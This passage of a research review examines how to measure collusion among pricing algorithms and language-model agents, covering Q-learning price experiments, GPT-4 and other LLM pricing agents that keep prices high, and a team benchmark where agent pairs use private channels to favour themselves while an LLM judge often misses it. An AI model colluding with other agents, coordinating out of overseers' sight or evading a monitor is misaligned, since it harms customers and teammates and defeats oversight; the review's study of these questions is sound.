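Competing sellers, unlike teammates in a benchmark, are not supposed to coordinate. If two sellers' pricing programs learn to keep prices high, customers lose money. Regulators then need to know whether the programs respond to each other or have merely settled on high prices, much as benchmark agents settle on a script.

### Two meanings of collusion

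Economists usually say that firms collude only if a scheme of reward and punishment keeps their prices high. Under such a scheme, a firm that undercuts its rival loses more from the rival's reaction than it gains from the cut. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) takes this definition of collusion from the economist Joseph Harrington.

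In *Artificial Collusion*, den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) analyse a small market where such a scheme is easy to see. Two sellers each choose a low price of 1.473 or a high price of 1.925. Suppose both follow a rule known as win-stay, lose-shift: charge the high price if the two prices matched in the last round, and the low price if they didn't. If seller A undercuts once, the following happens:

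| Round | A's price | B's price | A's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | high | high | 0.338 |
| 2 | low (the cut) | high | 0.368 |
| 3 | low | low | 0.223 |
| 4 | high | high | 0.338 |

A gains 0.030 in round 2 and loses 0.115 in round 3, so undercutting doesn't pay unless A values the next round's profit at less than about 27% of this round's. If both sellers charged the high price in every round regardless of what the other did, nothing would deter either from undercutting and earning 0.368 in every round.

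Others locate the harm in the high prices themselves, because customers pay the same whatever keeps prices high. Some computer scientists have used "collusion" in this broader sense. Calvano and colleagues defend the narrower sense partly on practical grounds, arguing that firms would soon abandon programs that kept prices high only because they had failed to find a better option. But firms may not notice that failure if the programs earn far more than they would under competition.

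### Two sellers that learn by trial and error

Calvano and colleagues let two Q-learning programs set prices in a simulated market. The products are similar but not identical, and each costs 1 to supply. If the sellers charge p₁ and p₂, seller i sells

qᵢ = e^((2 − pᵢ)/0.25) / [ e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1 ]

and earns (pᵢ − 1)qᵢ. The 2 stands for the products' quality, and the 0.25 for how different they are. The final 1 in the denominator represents the option of buying neither.

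The one-shot equilibrium, or Nash price, is 1.473. If both sellers charge it, neither can earn more in that round by changing its own price. A monopolist that owned both products would charge 1.925 for each. The formula gives these profits:

| Price 1 | Price 2 | Profit 1 | Profit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.473 | 1.473 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| 1.775 | 1.775 | 0.322 | 0.322 |
| 1.925 | 1.925 | 0.338 | 0.338 |
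| 1.60 | 1.775 | 0.353 | 0.227 |

In the last row, seller 1 cuts its price from 1.775 to about the price that would earn it the most in a single round. Its profit rises by about 10%, while its rival's falls by 30%.

Each program chooses from 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97, and sees both prices from the previous round. Its table has 3,375 entries, one for each of the 15 prices it could choose after each of the 225 possible pairs of previous prices. The program starts by choosing at random and gradually explores less. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions at each setting and usually stopped a session when neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds. In their main experiment, the programs' profits were on average 85% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. With three sellers the figure was 64%, and with four it was 56%.

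A similar measure for prices is the collusion index used by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*:

collusion index = (average price − 1.473) / (1.925 − 1.473)

The index is 0 at the Nash price and 1 at the monopoly price. An average price of 1.775 gives an index of 0.302/0.452 = 0.668, their main result. Sellers at that price earn about 87% of the possible extra profit, so a price index of 0.67 is much the same outcome as the 85% profit figure from Calvano and colleagues. Despite its name, the index measures only prices, so two sellers that picked at random from the 15 prices would average 1.699 and score 0.5.

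To find out what sustained the high prices, Calvano and colleagues used an impulse-response test. They forced one trained program to undercut its rival for a single round and then let both follow their learned strategies. If both had been charging 1.78, the rival typically responded by dropping to about 1.54, and most price wars ended after five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases, the program that cut its price first lost money overall. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the programs had learned to punish price cuts.

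### Auditing the punishment

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested this conclusion in October 2026. They trained 1,024 pairs of agents for 2 million rounds each, then switched off learning so that every agent followed a fixed table. The original pattern reappeared. When one agent was forced to cut its price, its rival lowered its own in 1,013 pairs, and in 1,006 pairs both prices later returned to their old level or cycle.

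They then forced one agent to raise its price to the monopoly level. A rival has no reason to deter this, because it gains customers when the other seller becomes more expensive. Yet the rival cut its price in 960 pairs, to about 1.51 on average, and both prices then returned as before. Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, had already found price wars after price rises. They also found that programs could settle on outcomes worse than the one-shot equilibrium and punish departures from those outcomes.

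The reaction to price rises shows that the agents don't single out undercutting, but it doesn't rule out punishment. A rule that punishes every departure from the usual prices can still make undercutting unprofitable. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) make this point in *Algorithmic collusion*, in reply to Epivent and Lambin. Under the standard "grim trigger" strategy, for example, a seller answers any departure, up or down, by charging the Nash price forever. Calvano and colleagues still find it puzzling that programs would learn such a rule by trial and error.

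The return to high prices is weaker evidence than it looks. With fixed tables, the last pair of prices determines the next, so prices must eventually settle into a fixed pair or a repeating cycle, called an attractor. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs of agents, all 225 starting points led to the same attractor, so prices would have returned after any disturbance. Even pairs of agents with random tables returned to their old prices in 70.4% of trials, compared with 99.2% for trained pairs. The trained pairs also returned faster, after about 5 rounds instead of 14.

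In 2020, Calvano and colleagues had found almost the same thing, with 92% of sessions returning from every starting point. They took it as a sign that the programs had learned to restart cooperation. A single attractor is compatible with that reading, because win-stay, lose-shift also leads every pair of prices back to the high ones, and that rule does deter undercutting. The finding therefore removes one piece of evidence for punishment but isn't evidence against it.

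Calvano and colleagues also noted that after a small forced cut, both programs lowered their prices even more before recovering. They thought this would be hard to explain if prices were just drifting back to a resting point. But two fixed tables can send prices in any direction before they settle, so this pattern isn't decisive either.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also paired the agents with a scripted grim-trigger opponent, starting from high prices. An agent that understood the threat would have kept its price up, but 1,577 of the 2,048 agents undercut the opponent within four rounds and never regained its cooperation. A seller's learned reactions to its rival's prices correlated only weakly with the most profitable ones (an average rank correlation of 0.18). The tables were large enough to hold a working punishment strategy, since the researchers wrote two by hand. These results show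 that the agents hadn't learned a general policy of cooperating with anyone who would punish a cut, but they might still have learned one that worked only with their own partner.

### Pairing sellers with strangers

The audit next used cross-play, which pairs agents from different training runs to expose private conventions. The average index fell from 0.669 to 0.134, equivalent to a price of about 1.53. It fell almost as far, to 0.138, when the two agents came from pairs that had settled on the same price, so disagreement about the price was not the main cause of the drop.

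Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) ran this test earlier, in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, with a grid of 20 prices. Their agents had profit-based index values of 0.70 to 0.87 in training, but earned about the Nash profit on average against agents they had not trained with. Pairs that had reached the same high price often reacted very differently to other prices, so agents from different pairs could move away from that high price when matched with each other.

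These results show that the agents learned behavior specific to their partners, but they don't rule out that this behavior included a threat. Two Hanabi players with a private code fail with strangers even though each responds to its own partner. Two sellers could likewise have a private punishment scheme.

It also matters whether the sellers can keep learning. When Calvano and colleagues rematched their programs and let them keep learning, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20% and then rose again. The programs stabilized in less than a tenth of the original training time, although at somewhat lower profits. Breaking up a pair of sellers may therefore lower prices only temporarily, but the effect could last a long time, since relearning took tens of thousands of rounds and a real market would go through each one at real prices.

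Eschenbaum and colleagues found that prices can stay high when agents change partners if each agent sees only its own last price. At some cost levels, prices were then as high with strangers as in training. An agent that can't see its rival's price can't punish the rival for cutting it. But algorithms can learn to punish themselves, according to *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, so the high prices may still depend on punishment. After cutting its price, for example, a program might keep it low for several rounds and lose money. A regulator that looked only for rivals' prices among a program's inputs would miss this.

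### Would undercutting have paid?

The most direct test of the economic definition is whether a seller could have earned more by deviating. The audit confirmed that a single forced price cut usually loses money, as it did in 946 of the 1,024 pairs. On average, the seller gained 0.035 in the round of the cut and lost 0.208 afterwards, with later profits discounted by 5% per round.

In this test, however, the seller goes back to its old table after one round and takes part in the price war. A seller trying to maximise profit could also choose all its later prices. Because the partner's table is fixed, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso could calculate the best possible plan exactly for every agent. They found an average gain of 17.5% over what the agent was earning. Only 124 of the 2,048 agents were already doing the best they could, and only one pair consisted of two such agents.

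For comparison, a seller whose rival stayed at 1.775 and never reacted could gain about 10% by undercutting in every round. The average gain of 17.5% is larger, which suggests that some partners' reactions help the undercutting seller, perhaps by raising their own prices at the wrong moment. Such reactions do little to deter undercutting. On these figures, prices stay high mainly because the agents have stopped experimenting and never find the more profitable strategy.

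Calvano and colleagues reported almost the opposite in 2020. In about half their sessions, both programs were playing a best response to each other along their usual path of prices, and the average loss from not playing a best response was only 0.2%. They concluded that even a clever opponent could gain very little. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso believe that this calculation let the seller deviate for only one step before returning to its own strategy. But Calvano and colleagues describe it as a comparison with the best response, which would include longer plans. Both teams have made their code public, so someone could apply both calculations to the same agents. Until then, the size of the gain remains the least settled and most important part of the dispute.

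Training may explain some of the difference. The audit used a fixed number of rounds and restarted the market every 10,000 rounds, which Calvano and colleagues had not done. To check this, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso retrained five pairs under conditions closer to the original, stopping only when the strategies were stable. The forced cut was unprofitable in all five, and the best plan still gained 10.4% on average, compared with 17.5% before. Five pairs are too few for a precise estimate.

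Another of their checks is less convincing. They predicted that coordination would weaken with a finer choice of prices, because the agents would have more situations to learn about in the same 2 million rounds. The index did fall, from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.33 with 50, 0.24 with 100 and 0.23 with 200. But 0.24 is also roughly where agents start in the original design. Their initial tables are set as if the rival chose prices at random, and den Boer and colleagues calculated that the best price against such a rival is 1.583, which corresponds to that index. With 100 prices, each table has a million entries, so if the audit used the same initial tables, its agents may have hardly moved from their starting strategy. That would also explain why the pairs' results were almost identical. Calvano and colleagues, who let training run until strategies were stable, still found a profit gain of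 70% with 100 prices.

The audit covers one kind of program in one simulated market. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso note that programs based on neural networks might learn real threats. They also stress that the high prices are robust, so customers are harmed whatever the explanation.

### The case for genuine collusion

In their 2023 note, Calvano and colleagues distinguish genuine collusion, where sellers expect retaliation, from spurious collusion, where sellers are missing a chance to earn more. They argue that how a program explores determines which kind it learns.

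They compared two ways for pricing programs to explore in a market with identical products. In one, the programs tried random prices less and less often. In the other, they started with unrealistically high estimates of what every price would earn and tried each price until the results lowered its estimate. Programs with no memory can't punish a competitor for cutting its price, so they should learn to charge just above cost. With random exploration, they settled at about 1.07 when the cost was 1. With the inflated estimates, prices stayed much higher.

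The researchers then gave the programs a memory of the last round. With random exploration, prices rose only when the programs also put enough weight on future profits, and profits then exceeded 80% of the monopoly level. Collusion theory predicts this, because the threat of a future price war can't deter a seller that ignores the future. The theory also predicts how colluding sellers' prices vary over booms and slumps, because undercutting is most tempting when demand is high. *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025) reports that the prices of Q-learning programs varied in the predicted way.

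These patterns are good evidence that memory and patience matter. Checking whether a deviation is profitable is a more direct test, because memory and patience also change how a program learns. Calvano and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that changing the weight on future profits also changes the effective speed of learning.

In simpler markets, researchers can read the learned strategies directly. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) finds that the most successful Q-learning programs in such a market adopt win-stay, lose-shift. Den Boer and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations with two prices, and in 41% of them both sellers learned this rule. In another 2.4% both learned grim triggers, and in 3.6% both always charged the low price. In about 53%, the sellers' strategies were not best responses to each other. Q-learning programs can therefore learn real punishment, but not reliably.

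With 15 prices, the number of possible strategy pairs has 530 digits, so nobody can classify them all this way. Den Boer and colleagues also showed that strategies without a punishment scheme can produce the same price pattern after a forced cut, so they reject that test as proof of collusion.

They also conclude, in the journal version of *Artificial Collusion*, that the programs can learn collusion only over periods too long to matter to the firms. With two prices, win-stay, lose-shift isn't stable until random exploration has fallen below 29%, which took 12,308 rounds in their main simulation. After that, both sellers must happen to try the high price together often enough to learn that it is profitable. Calvano and colleagues had acknowledged that learning took hundreds of thousands of rounds, which would mean several years even if each round lasted only a few minutes. But they pointed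 out that profits start to rise well before learning is complete.

### High prices from shared mistakes

If the sellers aren't responding to a threat of retaliation, something else must keep them from learning that undercutting is profitable. Martino Banchio and Giacomo Mantegazza proposed that this happens because the programs' errors become correlated, which they called spontaneous coupling.

A Q-learning program updates only its estimate for the price it has just charged. Suppose two programs without memory both charge a low price. Both earn little, so both lower their estimates for that price at about the same time. They then switch to the high price together and earn more. Because they tend to switch together, one rarely charges a low price while the other charges a high one, which is how it would learn that undercutting is profitable. Their estimates stay wrong in the same way, and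 prices stay high part of the time without either program reacting to the other.

If the explanation is right, more random exploration should break the pattern, because the programs would charge different prices more often. Having a program update its estimates for all prices after every round, including those it didn't charge, should also break it. According to the 2023 note by Calvano and colleagues, both predictions have held up in simulations and mathematical analysis.

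It also implies that programs must keep meeting the same partner for their errors to stay correlated. In September 2026, Arslan, Kim and Xiao ran a randomised experiment on the effect of keeping the same partner (*Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*). They used the same demand formula with 33 possible prices. Four agents stayed in two fixed pairs in some runs, and in others the pairs were reshuffled at random after every episode, which lasted about 50 rounds on average. The researchers also varied whether agents could see their rival's prices and whether they could send messages. Each agent had a small language model attached, but a Q-table effectively set its price.

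The researchers registered their main predictions before the experiment. In all 20 comparisons, fixed pairs earned more than reshuffled ones. The average difference was 27% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit (95% confidence interval: 20% to 35%). Simple Q-learning agents without a language model also earned more in fixed pairs in all 25 repetitions.

The effect of fixed pairing was just as large when the agents couldn't see their rival's prices and so couldn't retaliate. With hidden prices, fixed pairs settled at an average price of 1.66, compared with 1.58 for reshuffled ones. At 80% of the starting points tested, an agent in a fixed pair could have profited immediately by cutting its price, with no reaction from its rival. By the end of training, the effect was 52% of the profit gap with hidden prices and 15% with visible ones, though the second estimate is uncertain (interval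 −13% to 46%). The researchers made these comparisons after seeing the data, so they are less secure than the main result. Still, they are strong evidence that prices can stay high without any threat from the rival.

Arslan and colleagues also improved the impulse-response test. A seller may lower its price after a rival's cut because a lower price is now more profitable, rather than to punish the rival. In the market described above, if a rival cuts its price from 1.775 to 1.60, a seller's most profitable price for a single round falls from about 1.60 to 1.53, so a drop of that size can be explained without any threat. The researchers therefore subtracted the response of a seller that always picks the most profitable price for the current round. On the starting points where the other seller could see the cut, this response accounted for a third to a half of what had looked like punishment.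 The remainder was too uncertain to show whether fixed partners punish more, and the test had only about an even chance of detecting the smallest effect the researchers cared about.

A second successful test is harder to interpret. The researchers swapped the partners of agents trained in fixed pairs, and profits fell by 18% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit. The agents may have adapted to one partner, or agents may do worse with anyone new. Reshuffled agents had already met all the others in their run, so to compare the two groups, the researchers paired simple Q-learning agents from both groups with strangers from other runs. Agents from fixed pairs lost 28% and reshuffled agents 18%, but the difference was within the margin of error. Most of the loss seems to come from meeting a stranger, and the experiment can't show how much, if any, comes from adapting to one partner.

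The main result also doesn't prove that coupling is the cause. With only two agents, reshuffling made no difference, as the theory predicts, because each agent could only meet the same partner again. But an agent with several partners may instead be learning the best price against their average, which could also be lower. The agents' tables became more alike within fixed pairs, but when prices were hidden, about half of this similarity also appeared between agents that had never met.

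### Testing for regret instead of threats

A regulator that defines collusion as sellers punishing each other would have no case against sellers that can't see each other's prices. Harrington has proposed banning algorithms that reward and punish rivals, but Arslan and colleagues note that the ban would not cover these agents. In 2024, Jason Hartline and colleagues proposed a different kind of audit, based on regret, which checks whether a seller could have earned more by charging other prices, given what its competitors did.

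For each price p that a seller charged, an auditor looks at the rounds when it charged p and calculates

regret for p = the largest possible average of [ profit at p′ − profit at p ] over those rounds

where p′ can be any other price, and the rival's prices stay as they were. Averaging these figures over all the prices the seller charged, according to how often it charged each one, gives its calibrated regret. A seller passes the audit if this is close to zero.

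In Calvano and colleagues' market, two sellers at the Nash price have no regret. If both charge 1.775, each earns 0.322 but could have earned 0.353 by charging 1.60 instead, so its regret is 0.031 per round, or about 10% of its profit. At 1.53, the average price among strangers in the 2026 audit, regret would be close to zero.

The calculation ignores retaliation because it holds the rival's prices fixed. Two sellers that follow win-stay, lose-shift would fail the audit even though undercutting would cost them money in the long run, and they would fail by the same amount as two sellers that always charged the high price. The audit can therefore detect high prices, but not whether a threat of retaliation sustains them. According to Arslan and colleagues, a check for profitable deviations also flags most of the high prices among their agents with hidden rivals.

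This fits the view that the harm lies in the prices, but it has drawbacks. An auditor has to estimate what a seller would have earned at prices it rarely or never charged, which is difficult once a program has stopped experimenting. A seller can also fail because its software is poor, for example if it charges too little. Passing also doesn't guarantee competitive prices. Arslan and colleagues cite a 2025 theoretical study in which prices rise above the competitive level even though the first seller to choose its algorithm uses one designed to have no regret.

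## How can collusion between language-model agents be measured?

A Q-learning seller's strategy is a table of numbers, so researchers can freeze it and calculate the best reply to it. A language model has no such table, but researchers can read the plans it writes and rerun a game from an earlier round with different input to the model. Language models also need no training in the market, so the objection that Q-learning is too slow for real firms doesn't apply.

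Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put pairs of GPT-4 agents in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used, where the Nash price is 1.473 and the monopoly price is 1.925. Each game lasted 300 rounds. In every round, an agent saw up to 100 past rounds of both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits, plus its notes from the previous round. The researchers instructed each agent to maximise long-run profit, but it didn't know the demand formula and couldn't send messages. They had first tested five models as lone sellers, and only GPT-4 found the monopoly price.

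The researchers compared two prompts, with 21 games for each. The "profit prompt" ended with a reminder not to do anything that undermines profitability. The "undercutting prompt" included a suggestion to try risky or aggressive options and a note that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Both led to prices above the Nash price. With the undercutting prompt, prices averaged 1.689, about halfway to the monopoly price. With the profit prompt, prices were much higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits were close to the monopoly level. Agents with either prompt always answered yes when asked whether a lower price would sell more, so a difference in knowledge doesn't explain the gap. In February 2026, the researchers repeated the profit-prompt games with GPT-5.2, and prices averaged 1.79.

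### Fear of a price war

The profit prompt also led to more plans about avoiding price wars. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned price wars, so Fish and colleagues tested whether such sentences affect prices. They went back to rounds 2 to 13 of the finished games, deleted an agent's notes and planted a single sentence, such as a warning that drastic price drops could start a price war. Over 3,024 trials, the agent's next price averaged 0.039 higher than in the original game, or about 4% of the gap between the cost and the monopoly price. Planted sentences about undercutting lowered the price by 0.038.

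Both sets of trials deleted the old notes, so any effect of the deletion on prices can't explain the difference of 0.077 between them. That difference must come from the planted sentences, and the agents therefore act on their plans. But the experiment changed nothing about the rival, so it can't show whether an agent's concern about price wars came from the rival's behaviour or from text in the model's training data. It also covers only the opening rounds, while the high prices that need explaining come at the end of the game.

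The second kind of evidence is how agents reacted to each other's prices. Fish and colleagues fitted the equation

price now = a + γ × own last price + δ × rival's last price

to rounds 101 to 300, with a separate constant a for each seller in each game. With the profit prompt, γ was 0.484 and δ was 0.103. With the undercutting prompt, they were 0.280 and 0.022. In the profit-prompt games, a rival's price cut of 0.10 was therefore followed by a cut of about 0.01, which then faded over several rounds.

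Fish and colleagues say that this is consistent with reward and punishment. But a seller may follow its rival down simply because a lower price has become more profitable, as in the earlier example of a rival's cut from 1.775 to 1.60. The agents reacted much more weakly than the seller in that example, which corresponds to a δ of 0.4. Their prices may also have moved together because both agents were experimenting or settling on a price at the same time.

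Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. The profit prompt again led to higher prices, but this time the agents given the undercutting prompt reacted more to their rival (δ = 0.165, compared with 0.077 for the profit prompt), even though their prices averaged less than the Nash price. If reactions to the rival kept prices high, we would expect stronger reactions with the profit prompt. However, the agents seem to have largely settled on a price before round 101, which weakens these estimates.

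Collusion theory also predicts lower prices when sellers care less about the future. Fish and colleagues used a modified undercutting prompt to ask agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones. The average price fell only from 1.689 to 1.685, and the agents' plans became 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars. Perhaps any mention of the future made the models write more about it.

### What brings prices down?

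Stronger instructions about the future do lower prices. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, used a small version of DeepSeek-R1 in the same market and gave each agent a discount factor, 0.95 for "patient" agents and 0 for "myopic" ones. They ran ten games for each pairing:

| Sellers | Average price |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 1.80 |
| A patient agent and a smaller patient model | 1.78 |
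| A patient agent and a myopic one | 1.62 |
| Two patient agents, only one of which sees its rival's past prices | 1.58 |
| Two myopic agents | 1.47 |

Differences in patience and information brought high prices down, but a difference in model size did not. Prices were also low when a language model competed with a Q-learning seller, at 1.51 if the Q-learning seller had stopped learning and 1.58 if it was still learning. These figures slightly exaggerate the effect, because prices in those games never settled and Keppo and colleagues report the lower of the two final prices instead of the average.

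They also conclude that collusion fails with five sellers, because the reported price of 1.51 is only 3% above their competitive level of 1.47. But 1.47 is the Nash price for two sellers. For five sellers, the demand formula gives a Nash price of about 1.31, so the reported price is about 15% above the competitive level.

In another test, Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion. The instruction cut the average price of two patient agents from 2.31 to 1.04, but neither price is good for the sellers. By the market's formula, two sellers at 2.31 earn 0.239 each, little more than the 0.223 they would earn at the Nash price. At 1.04 they earn about 0.02 each, and either could more than triple its profit by raising its price. On the collusion index, the pair at 2.31 would score 1.86, which would suggest an exceptionally successful cartel.

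Collusion also depends on what the agents can see. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) started from a set-up like that of Fish and colleagues, in which Gemini 3 Flash agents charged about the monopoly price. Hiding the rival's prices roughly halved the collusion index, and so did replacing the round-by-round history with a summary. Doing both lowered it further, and it fell to 0.13 when agents also chose a range of prices with probabilities and revised it only every 50 rounds. Changing only the form of the agents' answers made little difference. They ran five games for each version.

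So these agents seem to use their rival's prices to keep their own high. They could be threatening to retaliate, or they could be copying a high price when they see one. Hiding prices doesn't always restore competition. In a market where the cheapest seller gets all the customers, Bichler and colleagues paired a seller that kept returning to high prices with one that couldn't see its rival's prices. The second learned from its own sales to charge slightly less, and earned 71% of the profit in the last 100 rounds. With a cost of 0.10 and a ceiling of 0.36, the market price was then 0.26, compared with 0.36 when both agents could see each other's prices. Each of these figures comes from one game.

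Garra tested three ways for a regulator to intervene, with seven games for each prompt:

| Intervention | Profit prompt | Undercutting prompt | Nash price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 1.40 | 1.47 |
| A warning that the market is monitored | 1.58 | 1.45 | 1.47 |
| Expected damages | 1.51 | 1.43 | 1.47 |
| A third seller with random prices | 1.33 | 1.29 | 1.38 |

The damages reduced a seller's profit if prices stayed above the Nash price, but the agents saw only the lower profit, not the rule. The damages worked better than the warning, which slightly raised prices with the undercutting prompt. But a penalty on high prices should lower them whatever kept them high, so the lower prices don't show that the agents had been colluding. The third seller had the largest effect, partly because it took customers from the other two.

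### Do the agents have a disposition to collude?

No single number can describe how collusive a model is if one sentence in the prompt can move prices from near the monopoly level to halfway down. A similar prompt change had an even larger effect in auctions. Fish and colleagues had two agents bid repeatedly for an item worth the same to both. Each agent earned an average of 11.5% of the item's value when told in the prompt that lower bids mean higher profits, but only 0.6% when told that higher bids win more often.

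This rules out a fixed tendency to charge high prices, but not a conditional one. A sales manager might undercut competitors when the boss wants market share and avoid price wars when the boss wants to protect margins, and the undercutting wouldn't show that the manager is unwilling to collude. The results support a conditional tendency, but not much more. Several models kept prices above the Nash price when their instructions stressed long-run profit, but with DeepSeek-V3.1 and the undercutting prompt, only 29% of Garra's games ended above the Nash price.

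A simpler explanation is that the models follow the tone of their instructions, setting high prices when the prompt is about protecting profits and low prices when it is about undercutting, whatever the rival does. Fish and colleagues have some evidence against this. When they paired agents with different prompts, the agent with the profit prompt charged less than it did with a partner that had the same prompt, so its price depended partly on its rival. The agent with the undercutting prompt earned more.

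### Measuring a coalition inside a team

Agents on the same team can collude too, if some of them serve their own interests at the expense of the rest. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, measure this in team tasks for which they can calculate the best result. They model each task as a distributed constraint optimisation problem, or DCOP, which has five parts, ⟨A, X, D, F, α⟩:

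- A is the set of agents.
- X is the set of decisions, and α assigns each decision to one agent.
- D lists the options for each decision.
- F is a set of reward functions, each of which depends on one or more of the decisions.

The aim is to maximize the team's reward, which is the sum of these functions. Unlike a Dec-POMDP, a DCOP has no sequence of states. The agents talk and then make their decisions, so it is easy to calculate what would have happened if some of them had chosen differently.

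Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara can each work on a report or do a side job. Each person who works on the report earns 6 points if all three work on it, and 1 point otherwise. Ann and Ben earn 7 points each from the side job if both do it, but if only one of them does it, that person earns 2. Cara always earns 3 points from the side job.

The best team result is 18, with everyone on the report. Overall regret is the gap between this and the actual total. An agent's own regret is how much more it could have earned by changing only its own decision. If Ann and Ben are the suspected coalition, then

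coalition advantage = Cara's regret − the average regret of Ann and Ben

| What happens | Ann, Ben, Cara | Overall regret | Coalition advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three work on the report | 6, 6, 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Ann and Ben secretly switch | 7, 7, 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Cara finds out and switches too | 7, 7, 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Only Cara switches, by mistake | 1, 1, 3 | 13 | 2 |

In the second row, Ann and Ben each gain a point while the team loses three. Cara could have earned 3 by doing the side job, so her regret is 2. Ann and Ben have no regret, so the coalition advantage is 2, which correctly indicates collusion. In the third row, the advantage disappears because Cara has chosen her best available option, although Ann and Ben still gain and she still loses. In the last row, the advantage is 2 again, but nobody has colluded. A positive advantage is therefore meaningful only when compared with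 what the same agents do when they have no opportunity to collude.

Nakamura and colleagues also describe how strongly a coalition puts its own interests first, with a weight λ:

coalition's goal = (1 − λ) × team reward + λ × coalition reward

In the example, if Cara stays with the report, Ann and Ben's goal is worth 18 − 6λ when they cooperate and 15 − λ when they switch, so they should switch if λ is above 0.6. The language models don't calculate anything like this. The researchers set λ loosely, through the wording of the prompt, and look for its effects in what the agents do.

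### When words and actions disagree

In the main experiment, Nakamura and colleagues gave two agents a private channel and compared them with agents that could talk only in public. They tested 19 models, with and without an instruction to maximise the pair's own reward. Another language model, GPT-5.4, read the messages and scored them for collusion from 0 to 5.

| | Higher coalition advantage | Judge's score up by at least 1 |
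|---|---|---|
| No instruction to collude | 11 of 19 models | 2 of 19 |
| Instruction to favour the pair | 15 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

The researchers conclude that most models tend to collude even without being asked. The count of 11 is weak evidence for this. If the channel had no effect and each model was equally likely to go up or down, at least 11 of 19 would go up about a third of the time. At least 15 would go up only about 1% of the time, so the evidence that the instruction has an effect is much stronger.

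The private channel also gave the pair an extra chance to plan, which could reduce their regret without any ill intent. In one message that the researchers present as unprompted collusion, an agent claims a task that suits its skills, suggests another task to its partner and proposes that they avoid duplicating work. Most people would call that good teamwork. Replacing the private channel with an extra public channel of the same size would show how much of the effect comes from secrecy.

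Across models, changes in the judge's score were almost unrelated to changes in coalition advantage, with correlations of −0.24 without the instruction and −0.14 with it. Some pairs gained an advantage while their messages looked innocent. Others agreed to favour themselves but often chose actions that didn't, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper".

Plans can fail because the colluders lack power or skill. In a simulated hospital, coalitions usually succeeded when they included the agent in charge of resources, but coalitions of ordinary departments often failed. In a task where agents divide up software jobs, some coalitions tried to persuade other agents by claiming authority or offering favours. In the worst cases, this made the coalition's own regret more than 2.6 times as high, because its members all went for the same job.

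A judge can detect a failed attempt at collusion, while regret can reveal harm even if the agents never discussed it. Neither measure establishes intent, and to calculate regret, an auditor must know the best team result and which agents might be in the coalition.

Agents' messages sometimes show collusion explicitly. In *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents*, a LessWrong post, agents with an optional chat channel agree on a price and promise not to undercut it. When pricing agents don't message each other, only their private notes can be read, and what these contain depends heavily on what the agents can see. In Bichler and colleagues' experiments, 96–99% of notes discussed the rival's behaviour when agents saw detailed histories that included the rival's prices, but only 3–6% did when they saw summaries without those prices. An agent that can't see its rival's prices may have little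 to write about the rival, so a lack of suspicious notes doesn't rule out collusion.

### Are the agents repeating textbook accounts of cartels?

Language models are trained on textbooks, court cases and research papers about cartels, including papers on this market. Their training data may also cover other tactics. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), for example, describes agents that divide up a market with several products, which a price index alone could miss.

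Fish and colleagues consider it an open question what in the training causes agents to avoid price wars, and suggest that publishing more antitrust cases could make this behaviour more common. Keppo and colleagues deliberately take no position on whether agents reason or recall, because customers pay the same either way. An agent that recalls a retaliation strategy and follows it also still responds to its rival, since it will choose differently when the rival cuts its price. It is doubtful whether an agent is colluding if it has merely absorbed the idea that price wars are bad and keeps its price high whatever its rival does.

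One way to test whether agents are relying on a memorized script is to disguise the market. Fish and colleagues did this to a limited extent by multiplying all prices by 1, 3.2 or 10, so an agent that had memorized the usual monopoly price would have been wrong in two-thirds of the games. But the agents still knew that they were setting prices against a competitor, as did the agents in the main experiments of Keppo, Bichler and Garra. A better disguise would keep the payoffs but describe the task as two machines choosing their settings. If the agents then stopped settling on the equivalent of high prices, the familiar story about pricing must have been helping them reach high prices.

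Bichler and colleagues varied the rival more widely, mixing prompts and models and also pairing their agents with simple programs. One program raised its price after every sale and lowered it when it sold nothing. The language model matched that price from the third round on, and both prices rose to the maximum by round 21. When the rival was a fast learning algorithm that kept slightly undercutting it, the language model gave up its high price after about 200 rounds. Each result comes from a single game, but both are hard to explain by a memorized rule that ignores the rival.

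The clearest test of whether the threat of retaliation keeps agents from undercutting would be to pair them with a rival that never reacts. Undercutting a rival that always charges 1.775 would raise an agent's profit by about 10%. Such a rival can't start a price war, so an agent that learns from its rival's behaviour should eventually undercut it. One of Keppo and colleagues' games came close to this test. One seller couldn't see its rival's prices and stayed at about 1.60. The other agent tried a higher price, noted that its rival's price was stable, and settled at 1.55, close to the most profitable price of 1.53. Garra's random seller never reacted either, but each agent also faced another language model that could.

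A variation would give two agents products that don't compete, while still describing them as competitors. If an agent still responded to the other's price cuts, it would be following a general idea about competitors, because the cuts wouldn't affect its sales.

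## What do construct-validity methods add?

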